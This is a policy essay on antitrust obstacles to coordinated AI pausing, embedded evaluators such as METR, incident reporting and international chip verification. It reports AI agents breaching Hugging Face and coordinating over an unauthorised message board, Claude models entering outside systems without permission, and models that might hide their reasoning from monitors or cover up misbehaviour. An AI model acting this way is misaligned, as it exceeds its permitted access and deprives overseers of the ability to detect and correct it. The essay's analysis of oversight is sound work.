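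Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which compares the harm to competition with the benefits. They condemn a few kinds outright, or "per se", such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, because these are so often harmful. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a formal pause as a limit on output. The labs then could not defend the pause with evidence of danger. The Supreme Court has made exceptions, as in a 1984 case about televised college football, where it applied the rule of reason because a sports league cannot exist unless the teams agree on some limits. AI labs would struggle to use that argument, since they already sell models without agreeing on a pace.

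Even under the rule of reason, safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was dangerous. Labs would have to show that their agreement made competition work better, for example by giving customers reliable information about which models are safe. That argument is stronger for shared tests than for a shared pause. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI labs, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never dealt with the companies. But a lab's lawyers would still have to consider that finding out could take years of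 litigation.

Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit can recover three times their losses, and can collect the whole sum from any one member of the conspiracy. If a court found that a one-year pause had cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each, the loss would be $240 million and the award $720 million.

The threat of such a suit changes the developers' incentives. In the assurance game, joint pacing is worth 4 to each developer, and racing against a rival that paces is worth 3. If the legal risk lowered the value of joint pacing by half a point, to 3.5, a developer would have to be 80% sure that its rival would pace too before it chose to pace, up from about 67%. If the risk lowered the value by 1.5 points, to 2.5, each developer would do better by racing whatever the other did, and the legal risk would turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

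### Which agreements carry the most risk

The main proposals differ widely in how much they restrict competition:

| Agreement | Legal risk in the US | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Low | Including prices, customers or release plans |
| Common test standards | Low to moderate | Using the standard to shut out a rival |
| Joint safety research | Low to moderate | Limiting the partners' own research |
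| Joint delay of releases | High | Fixing dates with no link to a test result |
| Joint cap on training | High | Leaving out an end date or a specific danger |

Shared standards are usually lawful, but companies can abuse them. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipes out of its code. The Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws applied. AI companies that wrote a safety test only their own models could pass would risk the same kind of suit.

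Agreeing to a delay can be legally risky for competitors even if the government would welcome it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* considers several companies that want to give the US government more than the 30 days of pre-release access that a recent executive order suggests. Each might fear losing ground by doing this alone, but if they agreed on a longer period, they could be accused of limiting output.

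The legal risk also depends on the pause's design. Felstead sees little risk in the version of *Coordinated Pausing* where each lab decides for itself, and the most in the version where the labs sign a formal agreement. A scheme in which each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work. Inspections, duties to notify other labs and penalties for cheating make a pause credible, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

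Felstead's earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), covers a range of cooperation, including joint testing, pooled compute and a pause. In it, Felstead starts from what labs could do by themselves and looks for ways to permit it, using existing laws on information sharing and joint research as models. In the 2026 article, Felstead concentrates on the pause and calls action by Congress the cleanest solution, because developers required by law to stop at certain thresholds would need no agreement with one another. Felstead supports clearer guidance from regulators in both works and explicitly rejects a general exemption for AI labs in the later one.

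There is some evidence that antitrust law already deters cooperation. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He testified, Just Security reports, that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about even discussing how to detect distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. They had not discussed how to counter it, although all of them would benefit. But companies also have an interest in blaming the law when they don't want to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an antitrust exemption.

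### Two cases against carmakers

Joint safety work can slow progress on safety. In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over devices to reduce car pollution. The companies had researched the devices together since the 1950s and shared the patents without charging royalties. According to the government, they had also agreed not to compete in developing or publicising the devices, and to install them only on agreed dates.

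For example, the government alleged that in 1964 the companies agreed to tell California's regulators that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. California then approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers were then able to fit their own devices a year earlier than they had claimed.

The companies settled later in 1969 without admitting the allegations, so no court ruled on whether they were true. The settlement barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls and required them to license existing patents without royalties.

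The carmakers allegedly delayed safety equipment, whereas AI labs that agreed to pause would delay the product that might be dangerous. The case is therefore a better warning about joint safety research and common standards, which otherwise carry less legal risk, than about a pause. If every lab promised to use the same method for monitoring its models, none could win customers with a better one. Labs can reduce this danger by treating a common standard as a minimum that each is free to exceed.

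In a similar European case, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million in 2021 for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although all three had the technology to do so. Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the cartel.

The Commission relied on Article 101 of the EU treaty, which prohibits competitors from agreeing to "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A joint cap on training would closely fit that description. The agreement could be exempt if the labs proved that it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves real competition in the market. Avoiding a catastrophe would be a large benefit, but nobody knows whether the Commission would count it under this test, or how the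 labs could prove it.

An American exemption would not protect companies in Europe, where they also could not find out in advance whether their agreement was lawful, as Amodei has proposed for the United States. Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. Companies have to assess their own agreements and accept the risk of being wrong. The EU does automatically exempt some joint research between competitors, but normally only if their combined market share is at most 25%, which the leading labs together could easily exceed.

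### Five routes to permission

American labs could reduce the legal risk in several ways:

| Route | What it covers | Main weakness for a joint slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Review letter from an agency | A specific plan that the companies submit | Does not stop suits by consumers or states |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, production and standards | Excludes most limits on members' own research and sales |
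| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A plan for national defence that the government sponsors | Needs a willing administration |
| New exemption by statute | Whatever Congress chooses | Congress has to pass it |
| Government order | Whatever the order requires | Officials need legal authority to issue it |

In a review letter, the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, gives similar advice. Just Security notes that both procedures often take months. The two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and have since asked for public comments on replacing them. New guidelines could describe when a pause should be judged under the rule of reason, but a judge in a private suit would not have to follow them.

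The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to joint research. If the partners notify the authorities, it also limits plaintiffs' damages to their actual losses, so the award in the earlier example would fall from $720 million to $240 million. Labs could use the act to study deception in AI models together, but they could hardly use it to stop training larger models, because it does not protect agreements that restrict the partners' other research, except where needed to protect confidential information.

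Under the Defense Production Act, which was designed for emergencies, the government can invite companies to make a voluntary agreement that serves national defence, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose, and officials supervise the companies' meetings. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust suits. In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. An agreement to hold back a technology, rather than increase supply, would be a much less familiar use of the Act.

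A lab that obeys a binding government speed limit is not conspiring with its rivals, because the government's order replaces the private agreement. Encouragement from officials does not give the same protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known about and approved of their efforts to raise prices. The Supreme Court ruled that this gave them no immunity without authority from Congress. Labs may still campaign together for a legal speed limit, even if they could not lawfully agree on one privately, because the Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust suits since 1961.

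### The Schiff–Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed a new exemption on 23 July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect sharing information or assistance about serious AI risks, and agreeing to delay or limit the development, training, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks. The risks include help with biological or cyber weapons, theft by hostile states, loss of human control over an AI system, and AI self-improvement that makes these dangers substantially more likely.

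Companies would have to tell the Justice Department in writing which risk justified a delay and how far the restriction would go, but they could begin without waiting for approval. If sued, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, with at most an insubstantial part of their conduct serving any other aim. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall danger. An amendment by Representative Bob Latta, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would also require notice to the FTC.

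A 60-day wait between generations of models could qualify if the labs linked it to a risk of losing control, but a general slowdown to give workers time to find new jobs would not. The exclusive-purpose requirement might also be a problem for companies that have described pacing as good for business. A plaintiff could quote Amodei's remark that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage.

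The bill follows a precedent from cybersecurity. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies still worried about private suits, so Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. Just Security, whose contributors advised the sponsors of the AI bill, presents this as evidence that guidance alone is not enough. But an agreement to withhold better products restricts competition more than the sharing of information about attacks, which the 2015 law protected.

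### What the companies asked for

In September, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Governments would permit the talks but not necessarily join them. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support" (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Altman soon announced that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

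On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in *Buist v. Anthropic*. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the case relies almost entirely on the companies' public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

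The companies could cite their later conduct in reply, since it looks more like separate decisions than a common plan. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait that OpenAI did not match, and Google kept releasing models quickly. But if companies slow down on different terms to avoid looking like a cartel, each has less assurance that its rivals will slow down too. No ruling on the plaintiffs' claims is known as of early December.

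Officials have mostly been hostile to an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an exemption at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion and noted that President Trump would set AI policy. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, which goes beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

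Congress has been more receptive. Senator Banks's office (2026) published Google's endorsement of the bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence legislation earlier in the year. No such exemption is known to have become law by early December.

### The case against an exemption

Ferguson's main worry was that established companies would use regulation to keep out newcomers and use an exemption to stop competing with each other. Hanley and Rao go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), calling the companies' request "a ruse". Executives who meet to discuss safety could also learn each other's prices and product plans, and use that knowledge after the danger had passed.

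A slowdown could hurt customers even if prices stayed the same. Someone who pays $20 a month for a service that normally improves every few months gets less for the money if the improvements stop. The plaintiffs in the *Buist* case make a similar claim on behalf of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). To argue honestly for an exemption, supporters have to acknowledge this loss and argue that the reduction in risk outweighs it. If the exemption left price-fixing illegal, labs could still compete on the price of their existing models, and might compete harder if they had fewer new ones to sell.

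Commentators also disagree about whether the labs need an exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether current law could already distinguish real safety cooperation from collusion. It probably can for incident reports and joint research, but a favourable ruling on a joint delay or a cap on training is much less likely, given how the Supreme Court has treated output limits and safety defences.

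The Schiff–Banks bill answers some of the critics' concerns by putting the burden of proof on the companies and letting the government go to court, but its other safeguards are weak. It explicitly denies protection to price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts that arise from information sharing, though it does not explicitly exclude them when they arise from coordinated delays. It also keeps the companies' notices secret and sets no maximum length for a delay. Congress could require the companies to publish a summary of each agreement, and make every delay expire after a few months unless an independent body found that the danger remained.

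## Shared inspectors, audits and incident reports

An inspector with access to every leading developer could tell each of them whether the others were keeping a promise to slow down. The inspector would not have to be perfect. In the assurance game, a developer paces once it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will. Suppose it starts out thinking its rival is equally likely to pace or race, and the inspector never accuses an honest rival but catches only half of the cheats. Of 100 rivals, 50 keep their promise and get a clean report. The other 50 race, and 25 of them also get a clean report. Two-thirds of the rivals with clean reports are then honest, which is just enough for the developer to pace.

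With five developers, where a single racer spoils the result, each developer must be about 90% sure that each of the other four won't race. The inspector therefore has to do much better, catching about nine cheats in ten. All five must also admit inspectors and believe the reports on one another, which is easier if everyone follows the same rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspection helps only if a bad report leads to a penalty.

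### An embedded evaluator at Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Altman responded that OpenAI would do the same, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

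Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic chose METR and set the terms by contract. 春夏冬 reports that the team has six members, who received company hardware, desks and about the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to speak to the team as they would to a colleague working on alignment.

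An evaluator on this team may not see customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's reason is that evaluators also work with other companies, and that architectural details are seldom relevant to risk but would be damaging if they leaked. Those details could be quite relevant to a pacing agreement, however. A developer under a cap on research compute gains most from designs that use compute more efficiently, and an inspector who cannot see the design may miss the improvement. Anthropic can approve access in such cases, but then the company under inspection decides what its inspector needs to know.

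METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards without the company's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain categories of information, such as confidential intellectual property, and has the final say on what falls into them. METR is allowed to tell the public how much access it had. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's permission to publish.

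If the evaluator finds something bad, METR can publish it but cannot stop a training run or a release. METR has criticised Anthropic several times under earlier arrangements. In a May 2026 review, it concluded that Anthropic's report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey behind it was small and badly framed. In October, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to the company's safeguards. It had also seen unpublished examples of worrying behaviour that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto that review but removed nothing.

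METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains why access to the private version of the report mattered. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was not false, but a rival relying on it could have badly misjudged how close Anthropic was to the threshold.

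### The White House accord

Six companies promised something similar on 29 September, when their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of protection that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

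1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

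The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, but the accord has no deadlines or legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei said it was only "a start", while David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

Basu also notes that, on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The first two layers would do little in such a case, because the people who run them work for the executives. An outside auditor and an independent board committee could bypass those executives if the auditor sees the warnings and the committee is willing to overrule management. The accord leaves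 each company to arrange its own auditor and committee. One company could satisfy the third layer with a short annual audit while its rival admitted a resident team, and neither would learn much about the other's pace.

By early December, Anthropic had a resident team. The closest public equivalent at OpenAI was a three-week exercise, listed by METR, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, as a METR employee had at Anthropic in March. The legislation Amodei outlined in November would replace a promise that a company can withdraw with a legal duty.

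### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face breach

When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, outsiders got a chance to investigate a serious incident soon after it happened. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They established that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days, using a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised. This matters to other developers because a safeguard that watches each agent separately could miss a plan that many agents make together.

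It is much harder for outsiders to find out why agents behave this way. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry should try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, find out whether it appeared suddenly, and judge whether the developer's remedies deal with the cause. Investigators would need to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, and the work could take weeks or months. METR suggests a narrower first inquiry to give the public basic facts sooner.

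Only OpenAI could supply the models, the transcripts and the staff. Outsiders can establish quite a lot about an incident if the company cooperates, but a company with more to hide would have more reason to refuse. Plane crash investigators avoid this problem because the law entitles them to the wreckage and the flight recorders. An AI inspectorate would need a comparable right to preserve and copy records, ideally before anyone knew there would be an inquiry.

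### Why a company may keep an incident quiet

The Frontier Model Forum is the industry's main channel for warnings between companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025, the forum announced an agreement that lets members share information about flaws in their models and safeguards, attempts to misuse or attack AI systems, and new abilities that could cause serious harm. For example, if one company finds a trick that makes a model ignore its safety training, the others can test their own models before the trick spreads.

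Such warnings are a club good, but the club has trouble making its members contribute. It can expel a member that refuses to pay its fees, because missing payments are easy to see. But when a member reports no incidents, nobody can tell whether it had none or hid them. A company that reports an incident risks lawsuits, bad publicity and new rules, and it may show rivals what it is working on. Most of the benefit goes to the companies it warns.

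*Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the world learned of serious failures inside OpenAI only because its agents happened to hit another company. Developers have since been more open. According to Mascellino, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta has also disclosed an incident. In those cases too, the models had reached beyond the company's test environment, so outsiders might have noticed. Failures that stay inside a company are easier to hide and may be just as informative about the next accident.

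Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and passes on the lessons. Pilots can trust NASA more easily than the aviation regulator because NASA has no power to punish them. The regulator also generally does not punish a pilot for an accidental violation reported within ten days.

California's law SB 53 instead requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving officials the means to check them. The paper recommends that the state make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and strengthen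 the organisations that evaluate AI. A legal duty gives companies a reason to report, but officials still depend on what companies tell them unless an inspector can also see the internal records.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Poor sharing of incident information contributed to the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but recovered in time. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues about the mistake, but the warning never reached the operators of a similar reactor at Three Mile Island. In March 1979, a valve stuck open there too, the operators made the same mistake, and about half of the core melted.

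After the accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission recommended that the nuclear industry set and police its own standards of excellence. The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. INPO began collecting incident reports and sending the lessons to all its members.

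About every two years, INPO also sends a team to each plant for a peer review. The team includes staff from other operators' plants, who know what good work looks like and bring ideas back to their own plants. The team spends about two weeks watching people run the control room, repair equipment and handle simulated emergencies, then discusses its findings with the plant's managers. INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

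INPO does not make the ratings public, but it reveals them to the chief executives of all the operators at their annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it. The operators also insure their plants through a mutual company they own, which requires INPO membership and charges less for plants with good ratings.

These pressures were sometimes too weak. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO, describes how INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant for years with little effect. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent a damning assessment to the directors of the company running the plant, and the company's two most senior executives left within months. The owners acted decisively only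 after the government had closed the plant.

American plants' output rose from about 56% of the maximum possible in 1980 to 88% in 2000. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit for these improvements, since it concentrated on the habits that prevent such shutdowns. But nobody can say how much, because every operator joined at once and there are no non-members to compare. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and stationed its own inspectors at every plant. Later, many plants passed to companies that specialised in running them. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that this consolidation, together with the deregulation of electricity markets, raised plants' output by about 10%.

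Peer reviewers also missed a serious danger. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole most of the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid. The leak had gone on for years, even though INPO had visited the plant and the NRC had resident inspectors stationed there.

### What AI developers would need to copy it

INPO's members had an unusually strong interest in one another's safety because a second bad accident could have ended the whole industry. Federal law also requires every operator to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million for each reactor an operator has.

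| | American nuclear operators after 1979 | Frontier AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Most had a local monopoly | They fight for the same customers, staff and investors |
| Effect of one company's accident | Could close every plant | Could bring rules for everyone, or send customers to a rival |
| Government | A regulator could shut a plant | No dedicated regulator has standing power to halt training |
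| Known good practice | Engineers largely agreed on how to run a reactor safely | Researchers disagree about how to measure the main risks |
| Membership | Every American operator | Chinese and many open-weight developers are outside |

Competition is probably the largest difference between nuclear power and AI. An electricity company in Georgia lost nothing by teaching one in Illinois to run its reactor better, because they had no customers in common. A method that makes AI agents more reliable improves safety and also helps sell the product. AI companies could share inspection results without sharing such methods, but the inspectors would still carry valuable knowledge from one competitor to the next.

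Frontier AI developers partly share the danger from one another's accidents. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it, which is how INPO wants its members to treat one another's accidents. But the breach did not close any other developer, and Anthropic held a record-breaking share sale less than three months after METR published its findings. Congress could strengthen the developers' common interest by copying the nuclear insurance scheme and making them all pay towards the damage from any one company's accident. Each would then have a financial reason to find out how its rivals were behaving and to demand inspections.

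Creating a regulator would be easier than establishing the tests it would need. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because scientists have no established way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. A model may do well on an alignment test only because training has taught it to pass. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence so that other researchers can help develop standards, instead of asking the public to trust an inspector's private judgment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that when METR's team started work, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said inspectors need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

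This objection applies more strongly to certifying that a model is safe than to checking compliance with a speed limit. To check whether Anthropic keeps to its 14-day wait, an inspector needs to know when the company finished a model and when staff first used it for research. The inspector can get both dates from computer logs, without any theory of alignment. A shared inspectorate could therefore start with narrow questions about dates, compute and who used which model, and take on harder judgments as the science improves.

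### Independence, secrecy and staff

Inspectors can come to see things as the company does. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. It takes no cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisors, Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

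METR's criticisms of Anthropic are evidence against the strongest version of this charge. METR also has other funding, with commitments of about $71 million raised in six months, and has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it does not depend on a single company's goodwill. But all these companies control its access. An evaluator could be honest about what it publishes and still be reluctant to press a company that might deny it access.

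Even a modest reluctance to report breaches would matter. Suppose an inspector finds 80% of breaches but reports only half of those, so that it exposes 40% of all breaches. A developer that started with even odds that a rival was complying can then be only 62.5% sure of it after a clean report. That is too low for pacing in the two-player game.

Accenture, the consulting firm that is Anthropic's other main evaluator, has a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic pays it directly, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, and that Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or from the government.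 Neither funding source exists yet.

There is good evidence that who pays auditors affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories, in which some were randomly assigned an auditor who was paid a fixed fee from a common pool. Other inspectors repeated some of these auditors' readings. The auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. AI developers could adopt the same design by paying into a fund that assigns evaluators and checks a sample of their work. They could also rotate evaluators between companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits its resident inspectors to seven years at one plant.

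But evaluators who move between rivals are a greater risk to trade secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much companies worry about this. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold anything "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is sensible if the purpose is to slow a race, but it also means that rivals have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing that evidence. A shared inspectorate could let a second team, bound by the same secrecy, examine the full evidence.

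A shared inspector that held the secrets of five frontier developers would also be a much more attractive target for thieves than any one of those developers. METR's August 2026 security update describes two incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and ran up a large bill. In May, others searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive.

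The shortage of people may be the tightest limit for now. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and only some of them evaluate models. A team of six for each of the five AI developers that signed the White House accord would require 30 people. METR also has to keep its Anthropic team apart from the rest of its staff, so one group of experts cannot simply serve every company. For comparison, about 110 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan in 2012, when the bank lost some $6 billion on trades the examiners had failed to stop. Accenture can supply more people, but few will have spent years studying how AI systems deceive their evaluators.

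### Models that are harder to monitor

Evaluators also rely on seeing what models are doing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that this is becoming more difficult. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had explained why this might happen in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from the institute, METR, leading developers and other organisations. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an inspector can read it for signs of a plan to misbehave. But further training by trial and reward could make this reasoning harder to follow, and new designs could let models reason without words. Models that can detect monitoring could also learn to hide signs of misbehaviour.

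Inspectors have to plan for a model's ability to hide its reasoning, even though that ability is not evidence of a wish to deceive. When METR investigated the Hugging Face breach, it examined the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. Investigators would learn less from a similar inquiry if the agents had left no useful account of their plans. Other methods, such as examining a model's internal workings, cannot yet fully replace written reasoning.

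An agreement could make readable reasoning a condition of training or using the most capable models, since a developer that trains a model to reason invisibly also deprives its inspectors of evidence. If hidden reasoning made models faster or cheaper, each company would be tempted to abandon the readable kind. Inspectors can still learn a lot from electricity use, chip schedules and interviews with staff. But as AI agents do more of the research, they will also write more of the records. In October, METR warned that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour, and recommended protecting the tools that record their actions as carefully as a company's most important security systems.

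## Checking compliance between countries

Governments could force AI companies to admit inspectors and preserve their records, but no higher authority could force the United States or China to do the same, and each would suspect the other of cheating. Amodei made coordination with authoritarian governments the last of his three steps and warned that verifying their compliance would be a serious challenge.

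Most proposals for checking compliance between countries start with chips. The most capable AI systems need thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to monitor from outside than algorithms because they are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from very few factories.

### Why a large training run is hard to hide

Suppose two countries agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume that it achieves 40% of that speed. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. The number of chips it needs is

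10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000) ≈ 29,000.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, 29,000 H100s would cost roughly $900 million. They would draw about 29 megawatts, as much as 24,000 American homes. A developer can use fewer chips for longer, but with 1,000 chips the run would take almost eight years.

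Satellites can usually find large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe a test in which software looked for data centres in satellite images. It found all those above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that size. Large data centres need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building, but a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection if a government deliberately hid them.

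### From counting chips to answering a breach

A system of checks would have six links, few of which exist between rival countries:

| Link | In use in 2026 | Prototype or partial version | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | Sales records and export licences | Software that reports a chip's location | An international register that follows every chip from the factory |
| Register data centres | Satellite images, building permits | Public databases of the largest sites | Declarations that rivals can check on site |
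| Declare workloads | Reports by developers to their own regulators | – | Declarations to a foreign government |
| Sample and check them | – | Tests on small models | Routine checks at frontier data centres |
| Inspect on challenge | A procedure for chemical weapons | – | The same for AI |
| Respond to a breach | Sanctions and export bans | – | Penalties agreed in advance |

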